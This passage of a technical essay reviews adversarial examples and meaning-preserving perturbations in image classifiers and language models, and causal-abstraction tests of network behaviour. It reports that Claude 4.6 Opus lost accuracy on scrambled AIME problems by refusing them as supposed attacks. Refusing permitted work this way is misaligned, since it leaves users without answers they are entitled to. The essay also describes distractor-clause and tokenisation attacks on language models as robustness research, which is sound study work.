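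Ilyas and colleagues would predict some loss of accuracy on clean images, since a robust network has to give up fragile evidence that helps on ordinary photographs. But the size of the loss varies. In RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table, the most robust network is only 1.1 points less accurate on clean images than the ordinary network, although it needed a larger design and far more training images. Another entry combines a robust network with an ordinary one. Its accuracy is 95.19% on clean images, 1.5 points higher than the most robust network's, and 69.71% under attack, 4 points lower. A designer can therefore adjust part of the trade-off after training.

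The results on photographs show that much of the early loss in accuracy came from too little data or too small a network. They don't rule out a hard limit like the one in the task of Tsipras and colleagues.

### What more scale would buy

Bartoldson and colleagues tested whether larger networks and more images would be enough. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality, then fitted the results with the formula

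loss = A / Nᵅ + B / Dᵝ + E

where N is the number of weights, D the number of training images, and the other symbols are constants. In their full version, B and E also depend on how closely the synthetic images resemble real ones. The first two terms shrink as the network and the training set grow. The last term, E, is the loss that would remain with unlimited resources.

According to the formula, the previous record-holder, a network with 267 million weights, was too large for its training budget. A network with 79 million weights, trained on more images with the same total computation, beat it by 71.59% to 70.69%.

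It forecasts that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would level off near 90%, even with unlimited synthetic images as good as real ones. Reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024, compared with more than 10²¹ operations for the paper's record network. The forecast is uncertain because it extrapolates across so many orders of magnitude, and it covers only one family of networks and one way of training them. It is better evidence that the existing approach is inefficient than that no approach could do better.

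Bartoldson and colleagues suspected that some attacked images no longer showed the original object. Three members of the team and GPT-4, a vision-language model from OpenAI, labelled the 2,629 attacked images that the record network got wrong. The researchers counted an image as valid if two of the four gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. Excluding the 727 invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

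That leaves 1,902 images that the network got wrong even though their original label still applied. The network misclassifies 632 test images without any attack, so the attack changed a correct answer for at least 1,270 of the 1,902. Between 13% and 19% of the test images therefore still yield genuine adversarial examples, though the panel was too small to establish this firmly. The rule for counting an image as valid was also lenient, so a larger panel might reject more images and lower the range.

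If the three people had labelled all the other attacked images correctly, their average accuracy would have been 90.46%, close to the forecast limit. This is some evidence for the forecast, but the match may be partly luck. The raters also mislabelled some of the unaltered versions, and attacks on a more robust network would produce different images, possibly including more whose true class had changed.

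### Perturbations that were not part of the training

A ball in one norm contains only some of the changes that leave the human-level variables unchanged, so a network can be stable inside the ball and fragile just outside it. For example, a change of ℓ2 length 0.5 can move a single colour value by half its range, about 16 times the ℓ∞ limit of 8/255.

Adversarial training in one norm gives partial protection against attacks in another. In *Adversarial Visual Robustness by Causal Intervention*, Tang, Tao and Zhang (2021) tested a CIFAR-10 network adversarially trained with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. It classified 55.46% of images correctly under ℓ2 attacks of length 0.5, while an ordinary network scored 0%. According to Bunzel, the 20 networks in RobustBench's ℓ2 category average 76.36% against such attacks, though many of them are larger than Tang and colleagues' network.

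A network's accuracy under attack depends on the attack method, even when the limit on the size of the change stays the same. Tang and colleagues trained one network on one-step attacks using mini-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Its accuracy was 22.12% against one-step attacks, 9.22% against ten-step attacks and 3.70% against AutoAttack. A network trained on ten-step attacks kept 13.52% accuracy against AutoAttack. The first network had learned to resist one-step attacks much more than to give the same answer for every allowed change.

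*Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) found that networks were more robust to ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks not used in training if they processed the image with a few convolutional layers before dividing it into patches. (The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the sizes of all the changes.) *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten networks from the CIFAR-10 leaderboard in all three norms and concluded that testing in only one can miss a network's worst failures.

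### Robust networks still accept noise as objects

All these tests start from photographs. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* instead examines everything that a network confidently assigns to a class. Its method starts from random noise and changes the pixels along the gradient until the network gives the chosen class a probability above 90%. Repeating this many times yields a sample of the network's "cats", and the paper then estimates how many dimensions the sample spreads over:

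dimension = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

Here λᵢ is the variance of the sample along its i-th principal direction. If ten directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the result is 10.

For each class of CIFAR-10, real photographs spread over about 10 dimensions, while the inputs that an ordinary network confidently assigns to the class spread over about 3,060 of the 3,072 available. Across 18 networks, these confidently classified inputs tended to spread over fewer dimensions when robust accuracy was higher, but even for the most robust networks they spread over about 250. Most of the sampled inputs looked like noise to people. Recognisable dogs, horses and deer appeared only for a few classes of the most robust networks, where the dimension was lowest.

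The comparison is imperfect because people would also call many drawings and grainy pictures cats, which the set of photographs leaves out. But people would not call pure noise a cat. Adversarial training has therefore made networks less sensitive to small changes in photographs without making them group images as people do. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), which examines robust ImageNet classifiers, including 17 from RobustBench, takes the same position in its title.

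### An instrument for removing confounding

Tang and colleagues tried to improve on adversarial training by modelling why networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples. In their causal graph, hidden patterns such as local textures and small edges influence both the image and the label. A network learns the resulting correlation between patterns and labels, and an attacker exploits it by altering the patterns. Removing such confounding normally requires measuring the confounder, which is impossible when the patterns are unknown.

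One way around this is to use an *instrumental variable*, which influences the suspected cause, is independent of the confounder, and affects the outcome only through the suspected cause. Suppose each unit of x raises y by 2, and a hidden confounder adds 1 to x and a further 3 to y. When the confounder is present, x rises by 1 and y by 5, so x seems to have an effect of 5. If a coin toss is used as the instrument and adds 1 to x, y rises by only 2, which is the true effect, because the toss is independent of the confounder.

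For images, Tang and colleagues used a random mask modelled on the retina. It keeps more pixels near a chosen centre than towards the edges. During training, they compared the network's internal features F under pairs of masks and added a penalty to the loss:

penalty = Σ over pairs i, j of ‖ αⱼ F(xᵢ) − αᵢ F(xⱼ) ‖

where xᵢ is the image under mask i and αᵢ is the share of the image that the mask leaves visible. If one mask shows 40% of the image and another 20%, the penalty is zero when the features are twice as strong under the first. The idea is that evidence from the object grows with the visible area, while fragile local patterns behave erratically.

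| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | mini-ImageNet, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.42% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Random noise (randomised smoothing) | 83.44% | 40.10% | 6.93% |
| Masks and penalty | 86.89% | 43.23% | 8.73% |
| Adversarial training, ten-step attacks | 83.94% | 43.18% | 13.52% |
| Masks, penalty and adversarial training | 81.35% | 54.21% | 19.30% |

On CIFAR-10, the method matched adversarial training of the same small network without using adversarial examples, and it kept more clean accuracy. It did worse on the larger photographs of mini-ImageNet. Combining the two methods worked better than using either alone.

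### Does the causal graph do any work?

The graph requires a hidden cause of both image and label. According to Chalupka and colleagues, annotated photographs have no such cause, so there is no confounding for an instrument to remove.

The penalty could still be useful as a preference for patterns that cover a large area. Tang and colleagues tested it on artificial images in which a triangle, square or circle determined the label and the colours of small blocks merely correlated with it. Attacks on an ordinary network mostly recoloured the blocks, while attacks on their network altered the shapes. But the shapes were larger than the blocks, so a preference for large patterns would explain the result as well as the removal of confounding would. To separate the two explanations, the small blocks could determine the label while the large shapes merely correlated with it, in which case a causal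 method should learn the blocks. Tang and colleagues accept that their method targets only fragile patterns, not meaningful ones such as the keyboard that usually appears beside a monitor.

The paper's ablations also suggest that much of the robustness comes from randomness. On CIFAR-100, the masks without the penalty gave 18.32% accuracy under AutoAttack, and adding the penalty raised this to 23.05%. Before masking, the method averages several copies of the image with random changes in exposure. With three copies, the default, accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 was 43.23%. It was 57.25% with one copy, which leaves the most noise, and 37.87% with five. The causal argument uses the mask as its instrument, but varying only the amount of noise changed accuracy by almost 20 points.

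Noise can make a network more robust, but it can also merely make the attack's gradients unreliable, so RobustBench generally excludes randomised defences that lack a proof of robustness. Tang and colleagues checked for this problem with longer searches, attacks without gradients and attacks with very large budgets, and the results were what a sound defence would produce. But they don't report an attack tailored to the method, such as one that averages the gradient over many random masks and exposures at every step. Until someone runs such an attack, 43.23% is best read as an upper limit.

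*CausalAdv* uses a different graph, in which nuisance factors correlate with the label, and trains the network so that this correlation influences its predictions equally for ordinary and attacked images. The method needs attacked images, so it builds on adversarial training instead of replacing it. A fair test of its causal part would compare the method with an equally strong penalty that only makes predictions on ordinary and attacked images agree. If both gave the same robust accuracy under a tailored attack, the graph would have inspired the method without adding to its robustness.

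RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard so far provides little evidence that causal graphs help. None of its 98 defended networks comes from a paper with a causal method in its title, and the leading entries rely mainly on large networks and synthetic images. Some causal methods may be missing because the leaderboard excludes defences that use randomness.

### Vision-language models

Image-text models learn from far more varied data than CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, but evidence from CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, suggests that this does not give them more human-like cells. CLIP scores how well a picture matches a description. A real photograph typically scores about 0.3 against a simple description such as "an image of a cat", and random noise scores about 0.25. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* reports that gradient search could turn noise into pictures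 that scored at least 0.6 for descriptions such as "a photo of a bedroom" but still looked like noise to people.

These pictures spread over more than 135,000 of the 150,528 available dimensions, compared with about 20 for real photographs. A meaningless string of letters gave the same result as real descriptions. This measures the range of images CLIP accepts, not how often a small change to a photograph misleads it. But if a model accepts such a wide range, almost any image is likely to have another close to it that the model gets wrong.

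In the study by Bartoldson and colleagues, GPT-4 gave the original label for 44.1% of the 2,629 images whose small adversarial changes had fooled the record CIFAR-10 network, while the three people averaged about 64%. The attack was designed for that network, and one aimed at GPT-4 would probably have caused more errors. However, GPT-4 did not label the clean versions, and some of its errors may reflect the difficulty of recognising anything in a picture 32 pixels wide. GPT-4 is also several generations old, so its error rate is a poor guide to that of current models.

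## Changes to tokens that keep the meaning of a text

Language models process text as a sequence of tokens, which are chunks of characters such as whole words, word endings or single letters. An attacker can change every pixel in an image slightly, for example from 120 to 121, but can't do the same to text because there are no intermediate values between tokens such as "cat" and "dog". The smallest possible edit adds, removes or replaces one token, and even that can reverse the meaning, as when "not" is removed from "do not take with alcohol". Limiting the number of edits therefore doesn't guarantee that the meaning stays the same.

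No norm ball can approximate the set of texts that share the same values of the human-level variables, so researchers have to specify which variables an edit must leave unchanged. For an arithmetic problem, these are the quantities and the relations between them. For a factual question, they are the facts the question is about. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), for example, counts an edit as preserving meaning if it neither changes the correct answer nor removes information needed to reach it.

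### An arithmetic problem with two edits

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, give a problem about Oliver, who picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and double Friday's number on Sunday. The question is how many kiwis Oliver has. The macro-variables are Friday's number F, Saturday's number S, the multiplier k and the total T:

T = F + S + kF = 44 + 58 + 2 × 44 = 190

The abstraction map takes the wording of the problem to F = 44, S = 58, k = 2 and the request for T.

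One edit to the problem changes Oliver's name to Marco. The name does not appear in the equation, so T is still 190. Another edit adds that five of Sunday's kiwis were a bit smaller than average. This introduces a new quantity, the number of small kiwis, but it does not appear in the equation either, because a small kiwi still counts as one kiwi. Any correct method must therefore give 190 before and after both edits. With the clause about small kiwis, OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted five and answered 185.

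If we replaced the clause with one in which Oliver ate five of Sunday's kiwis, 185 would be correct. The two clauses are about equally long and appear in the same place, so we can't use the number of changed tokens to distinguish the harmless edit from the one that changes the answer.

### The same characters in different tokens

The safest way to keep a text's meaning is to change only how it is split into tokens, leaving every character as it is. Most language models use byte-pair encoding, which builds a vocabulary by repeatedly merging the most frequent pair of neighbouring pieces in a large body of text. This method always splits a given text in the same way, but the vocabulary allows other splits. The word "cat" can be one token, "c" and "at", or three single letters. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) points out that all these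 splits decode to the identical string, so any difference in a model's output comes from the split alone. People cannot label the versions differently, because they see the same text each time.

In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran three models on 20 benchmarks, splitting the text either at random or into single characters. The last two columns give accuracy on GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems.

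| Model | Performance kept, random splits | Performance kept, single characters | GSM8K, usual split | GSM8K, random splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% | 87.3% | 81.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% | 82.0% | 70.3% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% | 73.9% | 50.8% |

More accurate models were also more robust, and finer splits generally did more harm. The splits were random, so these tests resemble tests with random noise on images. An attacker who searched for the worst split would probably do more damage.

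A different split can also raise accuracy. Llama's usual method groups the digits of a long number in threes from the left, so 1000000 becomes 100, 000 and 0. Grouping from the right raised accuracy on sums with ten-digit numbers from 36.5% to 70.2%. *Mind the Gap* (2025) reports a smaller effect on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, where joining the answer letter and the space before it into one token raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 61.47% to 63.93%. Some of a model's ordinary errors therefore depend on the usual split, so it is not a neutral baseline.

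Zheng and colleagues traced the robustness to instruction tuning, the training stage in which a model learns to respond to requests. Before this stage, models produced misspelt nonsense when given text split into single characters. They seemed to treat the odd splits as spelling mistakes and imitate them.

### Look-alike characters, spacing and layout

Replacing a Latin "a" with the Cyrillic letter of the same shape changes the characters as well as the tokens, but the text looks the same to readers. In the kiwi problem, this replacement can't affect the answer. It could matter in a computer program, where the two letters may name different variables.

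Readers can see changes to spacing and layout, but these rarely affect a question's meaning. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier study in which accuracy differed by up to 76 percentage points between formats with the same meaning, which varied only in details such as separators, capital letters and spaces. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the character that separates the worked examples in a prompt, such as a comma or a new line. Performance on MMLU varied by up to 23% in either direction, and larger models were no more stable. By choosing the separator, they could put any of the models at the top of the ranking. Telling the model which separator the prompt used made it more robust.

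Some of these losses occur even though the model answered correctly. A program usually extracts the answer from the model's output, and it may fail if the answer has an unexpected form. For example, it may record an error if the model writes "one hundred and ninety" instead of "190". *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) examined 140,000 outputs from four models on seven tasks, using five families of formatting instructions. Differences in accuracy depended strongly on whether the program could read the answer. The largest format effects therefore probably overstate how often a change of format leads a model to a different answer.

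### Typing errors and new names

Romanou and colleagues tested commercial and open models on six multiple-choice benchmarks. For each group of edits, they found the edit that lowered accuracy most on each benchmark and averaged those drops.

| Model | Typing errors and other word-level edits | Extra characters around the prompt | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.49% | 1.87% | 0.38% |
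| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.32% | 0.77% | 5.66% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.49% | 6.65% | 0.88% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.42% | 21.61% | 0.00% |

Extra characters harmed the commercial models far less than the small open model, but word-level edits harmed all four models to a similar degree. The drops are larger than a typical user would see because they come from choosing the most harmful edit. Character-level typing errors alone lowered Claude Opus 4.5's MMLU score by about 2%. GPT-5 might also have done better with more reasoning.

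Average accuracy can hide changes that cancel out, so Romanou and colleagues also measured how often the same question switched between right and wrong:

total variance of correctness = variance between questions + average variance within a question

Suppose a model gets half the questions right in every version and the other half right in only half of the versions. Its accuracy is 75%, so the total variance is 0.75 × 0.25, or 0.1875. The variance within a question is 0 for the stable half and 0.25 for the rest, which averages 0.125, so wording accounts for two thirds of the total variance. In the actual tests, wording accounted for up to half of a model's variance. Each model answered each version only once, so this share may include random variation that would have appeared even with identical wording.

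A language model judged 100 examples of each kind of edit on each benchmark, and three experts labelled further samples of the riskiest kinds, such as typing errors and deleted short words. The edited question kept all the crucial information in 99.8% of the judged cases.

*Fragile Reasoning* (2026) uses edits that are even easier to verify. The two problems in each of its 677 pairs differ only in people's names or in how a number is written, such as "$5" and "5 dollars". It records a "flip" when a model solves the original but not the edited version. Each flip is an adversarial pair, because the edit leaves the correct answer unchanged. But the number of flips can overstate the net loss of accuracy, because it leaves out problems that the model solves only after the edit.

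A problem with new numbers is not an adversarial example, because the macro-variables and the correct answer change. Mirzadeh and colleagues wrote 50 versions of each of 100 GSM8K problems with new names and numbers, and found that most models did worse on them. However, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models and found a statistically significant change in only 8. Larger numbers in the new versions explained half of those cases.

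### Synonyms and paraphrases

Rewording is more likely than a typing error to change a text's meaning, because few synonyms are exact. For example, replacing "at least ten" with "more than ten" changes the answer when the number is ten. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* cites a gap of 45.48 points between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat, a model from 2023. Romanou and colleagues found that paraphrasing had little effect on most of the models they tested. They suggest that this may be partly because GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, since a model tends to standardise unusual language when it rewrites a text, which may make questions easier.

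*perturber* (2026), which describes a tool for making such edits, lists twelve multiple-choice questions on which an edit changed a model's answer from correct to wrong. Llama-3.3-70B judged each edited question equivalent in meaning to the original. This is weaker evidence than a human check, since Llama may miss a small but important difference in wording. The twelve questions were also chosen as illustrations, so they do not show how often rewording causes errors.

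### An added irrelevant sentence

The clause about small kiwis comes from GSM-NoOp, a set of problems to which Mirzadeh and colleagues added clauses that seem relevant but do not affect the answer. Accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.1% for GPT-4o and from 92.7% to 77.4% for o1-preview, an early reasoning model that works through a problem at length before answering. Phi-3-mini, a small open model, fell from 80.7% to 18.0%. Only some models improved when they were shown eight solved versions of the same problem without the added clause.

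Some of these errors are clear, such as o1-preview's answer to a problem in which Liam buys school supplies at today's prices. The problem includes the irrelevant fact that prices were 10% lower last year. The correct total is $291, but o1-preview subtracted 10% and answered $261.90.

Other added clauses may change a problem's meaning. One problem asks how much more ten loaves at $9 cost than ten muffins at $3, "if we plan to donate" three loaves and two muffins. The intended answer is $60, but o1-preview and o1-mini compared only the food that was kept and answered $39. People usually assume that a writer mentions something for a reason, so some might also answer $39. The added clause may have changed the question, and therefore a macro-variable.

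In *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, Qu and Gomes (2026) separated the effect of apparent relevance from other effects of adding text. They rebuilt the problem set, which the original team had not released, and wrote neutral sentences of matching length for comparison. The models wrote out their reasoning before answering.

| Text added to the problem | Llama-3.3-70B | Gemma-2-9B |
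|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95.0% | 85.9% |
| Neutral sentence without a number | 94.1% | 85.6% |
| Neutral sentence with a number | 89.8% | 78.3% |
| Irrelevant clause that seems relevant, with the same number | 78.0% | 55.6% |

For Llama, the extra length lowered accuracy by about 1 percentage point, the unused number by about 4 and the apparent relevance by about 12. The 4-point drop is the clearest failure, because a neutral sentence gives a reader no reason to use its number. The 12-point drop is harder to interpret, since Qu and Gomes chose clauses to be plausible enough to distract. They checked a sample by hand to make sure the correct answer had not changed. Giving the same problems to people would show how much of the drop is a normal response to a misleading text.

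Qu and Gomes also looked for where the error arises in Llama's 80 layers. They took problems that the model solved with the neutral sentence but not with the distracting clause, and copied its internal representation of the neutral problem into the failing run. Copying at layer 22 or earlier fully restored the probability of the correct answer, but copying at layer 36 restored only a tenth of it. On ordinary problems, the model settles on its sequence of operations between layers 22 and 36 and fills in the numbers at about layer 40. The clause therefore seems to corrupt the plan of operations, not the arithmetic or the reading of the text. The kiwi answers show the same pattern, since both models correctly worked out 88 kiwis for Sunday and then needlessly subtracted 5.

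In the same layers, Qu and Gomes identified 134 attention heads (components that move information between tokens) whose output worked against using the distracting clause. Doubling their output corrected 51% of the failures, compared with 19% for random heads elsewhere. However, doubling the output of the heads that favoured the clause also corrected 33%, so the heads do not divide neatly into helpful and harmful ones.

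### Sentences that mislead on many different problems

*Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* (Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) looked for irrelevant sentences that would cause errors on any maths problem. A language model repeatedly edited problems until another model, DeepSeek V3, got them wrong. This succeeded for 574 of 1,618 problems, and 114 of those edited problems also seemed to cause errors in the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. The researchers checked these by hand and found that only 60% had kept their original meaning. R1's answer was wrong on about 80% of the problems that had, so roughly half of the apparent successes were genuine, even though the method included an automatic check of meaning.

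Rajeev and colleagues then added three fixed sentences to 225 new problems. The sentences were advice to save 20% of one's earnings, a statement that cats sleep for most of their lives, and a question about whether the answer could be around 175. R1's error rate rose from 1.5% to 4.5%, but the higher figure counts a problem as an error if R1 failed with any of the three sentences. If each attempt had an independent 1.5% chance of failing, three attempts would produce at least one error 4.4% of the time. The results for single sentences are therefore more informative. The advice on saving multiplied R1's errors by 1.7, and the question about 175 doubled them. The cat sentence had no effect on R1, although Rajeev and colleagues write in the abstract that it more than doubles the chance of an error.

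The published example of the question about 175 also needs correcting. Jim and Bob together weigh 200 pounds, and Bob's weight minus three times Jim's is a quarter of Bob's weight. The paper lists the model's answer as changing from 171.43 to 160, but 160 is correct. If Bob weighs 160 pounds, Jim weighs 40, and 160 − 120 = 40, which is a quarter of Bob's weight.

Longer distractions also affect reasoning models. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) added random documents, unrelated chats or misleading text to 11 benchmarks. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, Gemini-2.5-Pro fell from 87.7% to between 81.3% and 83.3%. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 76.0% to about 70% with random documents or chats, and to 41.4% with misleading text. The paper's headline drop of 80% comes from a small model's average across all the benchmarks. Some of those benchmarks require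 a model to find facts in documents, and there a misleading document less clearly counts as irrelevant. *DAGGER* (2026) found that reasoning models lost 14.2 to 19.9 points on maths problems with distractors, while using about five times as many tokens as standard models.

### Has the effect shrunk?

Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, tested newer models on AIME problems rewritten in 13 ways, such as reversing the words, writing the text in a zigzag or interleaving it with another problem. The prompt explained the rule wherever decoding required one. The original problem can be recovered exactly, so the correct answer stays the same, but the model has to decode the text before solving it, which is harder than ignoring a change of wording.

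On average, GPT-5.4 lost 3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 8%, while two smaller open models lost 47% and 53%. Claude 4.6 Opus lost 52%, which Golikov and colleagues attribute to refusals rather than faulty reasoning. They suspect its safety filters misclassified the scrambled text as an attack. They also counted answers that were cut off by the length limit as failures, which may overstate some models' losses.

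Layout affects the strongest models less than it affected earlier ones. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) summarises an earlier comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in which sensitivity to format fell with capability but did not disappear. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 fit this trend, since extra characters lower their performance only slightly. Robustness to typing errors has improved less, at least in GPT-5 when it does little reasoning.

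In 2024, irrelevant clauses lowered accuracy by 32 points for GPT-4o and 15 for o1-preview, and the drop is probably smaller still in the leading models of 2026. Qu and Gomes also used models from 2024, so their study helps explain the failure but doesn't show how common it still is. Running their problems and neutral controls on current models would show that.

### Is there a text counterpart of non-robust features?

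School maths problems contain cues that could work like the non-robust features of images. Most numbers in a problem are needed for the answer, and the word "discount" usually calls for multiplication. Mirzadeh and colleagues found that models often multiplied when they saw "discount", whatever the context. This cue is useful on ordinary problems, but it can lead to the wrong operation when a problem includes an irrelevant clause.

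Older studies partly support this comparison. *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (2018) identified the words that most influenced a model's choice of operation, then added phrases that contained those words but did not change the question. Four such phrases together cut accuracy from 33.5% to 3.3%, while phrases made from words with little influence cut it only to 27.1%. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019) found that added word sequences that misled one reading-comprehension model also misled models with different architectures and ways of splitting text. As with images, this transfer shows that the models share a weakness, but does not show that they learned the same cues.

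None of these text studies includes an equivalent of the relabelled image sets of Ilyas and colleagues. For maths problems, researchers could add clauses that make a model choose a particular wrong operation, and label each problem with that operation according to a fixed rule. They would then train a new model on these problems and test it on ordinary ones. If it chose the right operations, the clauses would have to contain cues that are useful in ordinary text. Readers could see these cues, unlike those in images.

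Unusual token splits are less likely to be a counterpart of non-robust features. If a model's training text always splits words in the usual way, the other splits never appear there, so they cannot have predicted anything. Their pieces may carry associations from other words that contain them, but most of the errors they cause are probably failures to handle unfamiliar input.

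## What correctness at the coarse level does and does not guarantee

An image classifier can pass every test that changes the object shown and still misclassify a particular picture. Suppose a tester replaces a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, and the classifier's answer changes from "cat" to "dog". Its answers also change correctly for every other pair of ordinary photographs, so it seems to have the right coarse model, in which the object shown determines the answer. Then an attacker perturbs one of the cat photographs without changing what it shows, and the classifier answers "dog".

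These results are compatible because a vast number of different pictures can realise the same macro-state, such as "the picture shows a cat". The tester found that the network is right about those that ordinary photography produces, but exact causal abstraction requires it to be right about all of them. How far a network falls short depends on how one counts the exceptions.

### Worst-case and expected distance

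Beckers and colleagues hold that coarse scientific models are generally only approximate. Their running example is a coarse model of El Niño, built from maps of wind and sea temperature, whose predictions were close to the actual outcomes but not exact. To measure such discrepancies, let d(i) be the error for a micro-level intervention i. This is the gap between the fine model's result for i, translated to the coarse level, and the coarse model's result for the counterpart of i. For a classifier, d(i) can be 0 if the two results agree and 1 if they differ.

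The worst-case distance is the largest gap that any allowed intervention produces:

worst-case distance = max over i of d(i)

The expected distance averages over the different ways to carry out each macro-level intervention m:

expected distance = max over m of [ Σ over i that realise m of P(i | m) · d(i) ]

Here P(i | m) is the probability that someone who carries out m does so by means of i. (The full definitions also cover chance conditions outside the model, which a trained classifier doesn't have.) The expected distance still takes the maximum over m, so it would be 0.5 for a network that classified every cat correctly but misclassified half the dogs.

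Beckers and colleagues justify the averaging with the example of heating a room to 70°F. One could superheat one corner and freeze the rest until the average temperature reached 70°F. A heater with a fan almost never does this, so a modeller who knows about the fan can give that possibility very little weight.

Suppose a network errs on 1 in 1,000 realisations of each object, and all realisations are equally likely. Its expected distance is 0.001 and its worst-case distance is 1. A user who shows the network random realisations will see an error about once in 1,000 tries, but an adversary who can pick any realisation can cause an error every time.

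We can also describe the adversary as drawing from a different P(i | m), concentrated on the realisations that fail. If the adversary picks a failing one 99% of the time, the expected distance is 0.99, although the network hasn't changed. The expected distance therefore depends on both the network and how inputs are chosen.

Beckers and colleagues require P(i | m) to be above zero for every realisation of m, so the expected distance is zero only if the abstraction is exact. However, a failing realisation can raise that distance by an arbitrarily small amount, and random tests easily miss such failures. With a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, there is a 37% chance that 1,000 random realisations will reveal no error.

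An adversary with a perturbation budget can choose only realisations within that budget of the original photograph, so the damage also depends on how close the network's failures are to ordinary photographs. In ordinary networks, nearly every photograph has a failure close enough to reach with a small budget.

### When merging fine-grained states is safe

Both distances allow a coarse model to be wrong about some realisations. A stricter rule lets a modeller merge two micro-states only if they have the same coarse-level effects. Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, call this the abstract invariance condition. Total cholesterol violates this condition when the effect is heart disease, as does "the picture shows a cat" when the effect is an ordinary network's answer.

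Xia and Bareinboim relax the condition by treating a macro-level intervention as a random choice among its realisations. In their example, two insurance plans are cheap, but one leads to an approved claim 90% of the time and the other only 10%, so "buy a cheap plan" has no single effect. The more reputable of two companies sells the good cheap plan four times as often as the bad one, so a cheap plan bought there in those proportions leads to approval 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of the time. This makes the coarse model consistent, but a salesperson who steers every customer to the bad plan would lower the rate to 10%. Similarly, "show the network a cat" can have one well-defined effect when the images are ordinary photographs and another when an attacker chooses them.

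Kroeger, Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Learning Invariances for Causal Abstraction Inference*, keep the strictest form of the condition and look for groupings that are certain to satisfy it. If the modeller knows nothing about the fine model's equations, the only safe choice is to merge nothing. In their example, merging a picture with a copy rotated by 90 degrees is safe if the label is "cat" or "dog", but not if the label records whether the animal is on its side.

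The modeller can do better by supplying known invariances, which are transformations that never affect the outcome. Kroeger and colleagues prove that merging all micro-states connected by a chain of these transformations is then safe, and that no coarser grouping is guaranteed to be safe. For example, in an election with three districts and two candidates, the votes can fall in eight patterns. If it doesn't matter which district cast which vote, the eight patterns merge into four cells, for zero, one, two or three votes for the first candidate.

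The guarantee depends on the invariances assumed. In an experiment on about 6,000 chest X-rays, Kroeger and colleagues assumed that changes such as shifting, zooming, flipping and blurring the image make no difference. Their method estimated a treatment's effect more accurately than an earlier one that assumed no invariances. Adversarial examples show that tiny pixel changes can alter a network's answers, and such changes can sometimes alter people's answers too. If we assumed that they never matter, the theorem would merge all images into a single cell, because chains of changes of at most 8/255 connect every image to every other.

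### Interchange interventions

Geiger and colleagues present causal abstraction as a theoretical foundation for mechanistic interpretability, the search for simple algorithms that faithfully describe what happens inside a network. Researchers usually test a proposed algorithm by swapping internal values between inputs, as Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) describe in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*.

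In one of their tasks, a language model reads a sentence that introduces two people, say Ann and Ben, and ends with "Ben gave it to". The right continuation is "Ann". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first or second, and its answer is the other person's name. The test, called an interchange intervention, works as follows:

1. Run the model on a source sentence in which the giver is the person named first, and record the internal values that supposedly encode the variable.
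2. Run the model on the sentence about Ann and Ben, but replace those internal values with the recorded ones.
3. Make the same swap in the algorithm. It now treats Ann, who was named first, as the giver and returns "Ben".
4. Check whether the model also answers "Ben".

The score, called interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of sentence pairs for which the model and the algorithm agree.

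All the swapped values come from actual inputs. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* shows that agreement under every such swap is equivalent to constructive abstraction restricted to certain internal states. This restriction doesn't explain why adversarial examples occur, because an attacked photograph is also an actual input. A classifier that agreed with the coarse model on all inputs would have no adversarial examples.

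Testers, however, use samples. If 10,000 randomly drawn pairs all agree, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 pairs drawn in the same way would disagree. This limits the expected distance for that way of drawing pairs, but not the worst-case distance, because a random draw from ordinary photographs will practically never include an attacked one. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) makes this dependence explicit by evaluating an abstraction only relative to a stated set of interventions and environments. For an image classifier, a tester could include attacked photographs among the sources, and the coarse model would fail the test if internal values from a perturbed cat photograph made the network answer "dog".

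### Alignment maps that make the test too easy

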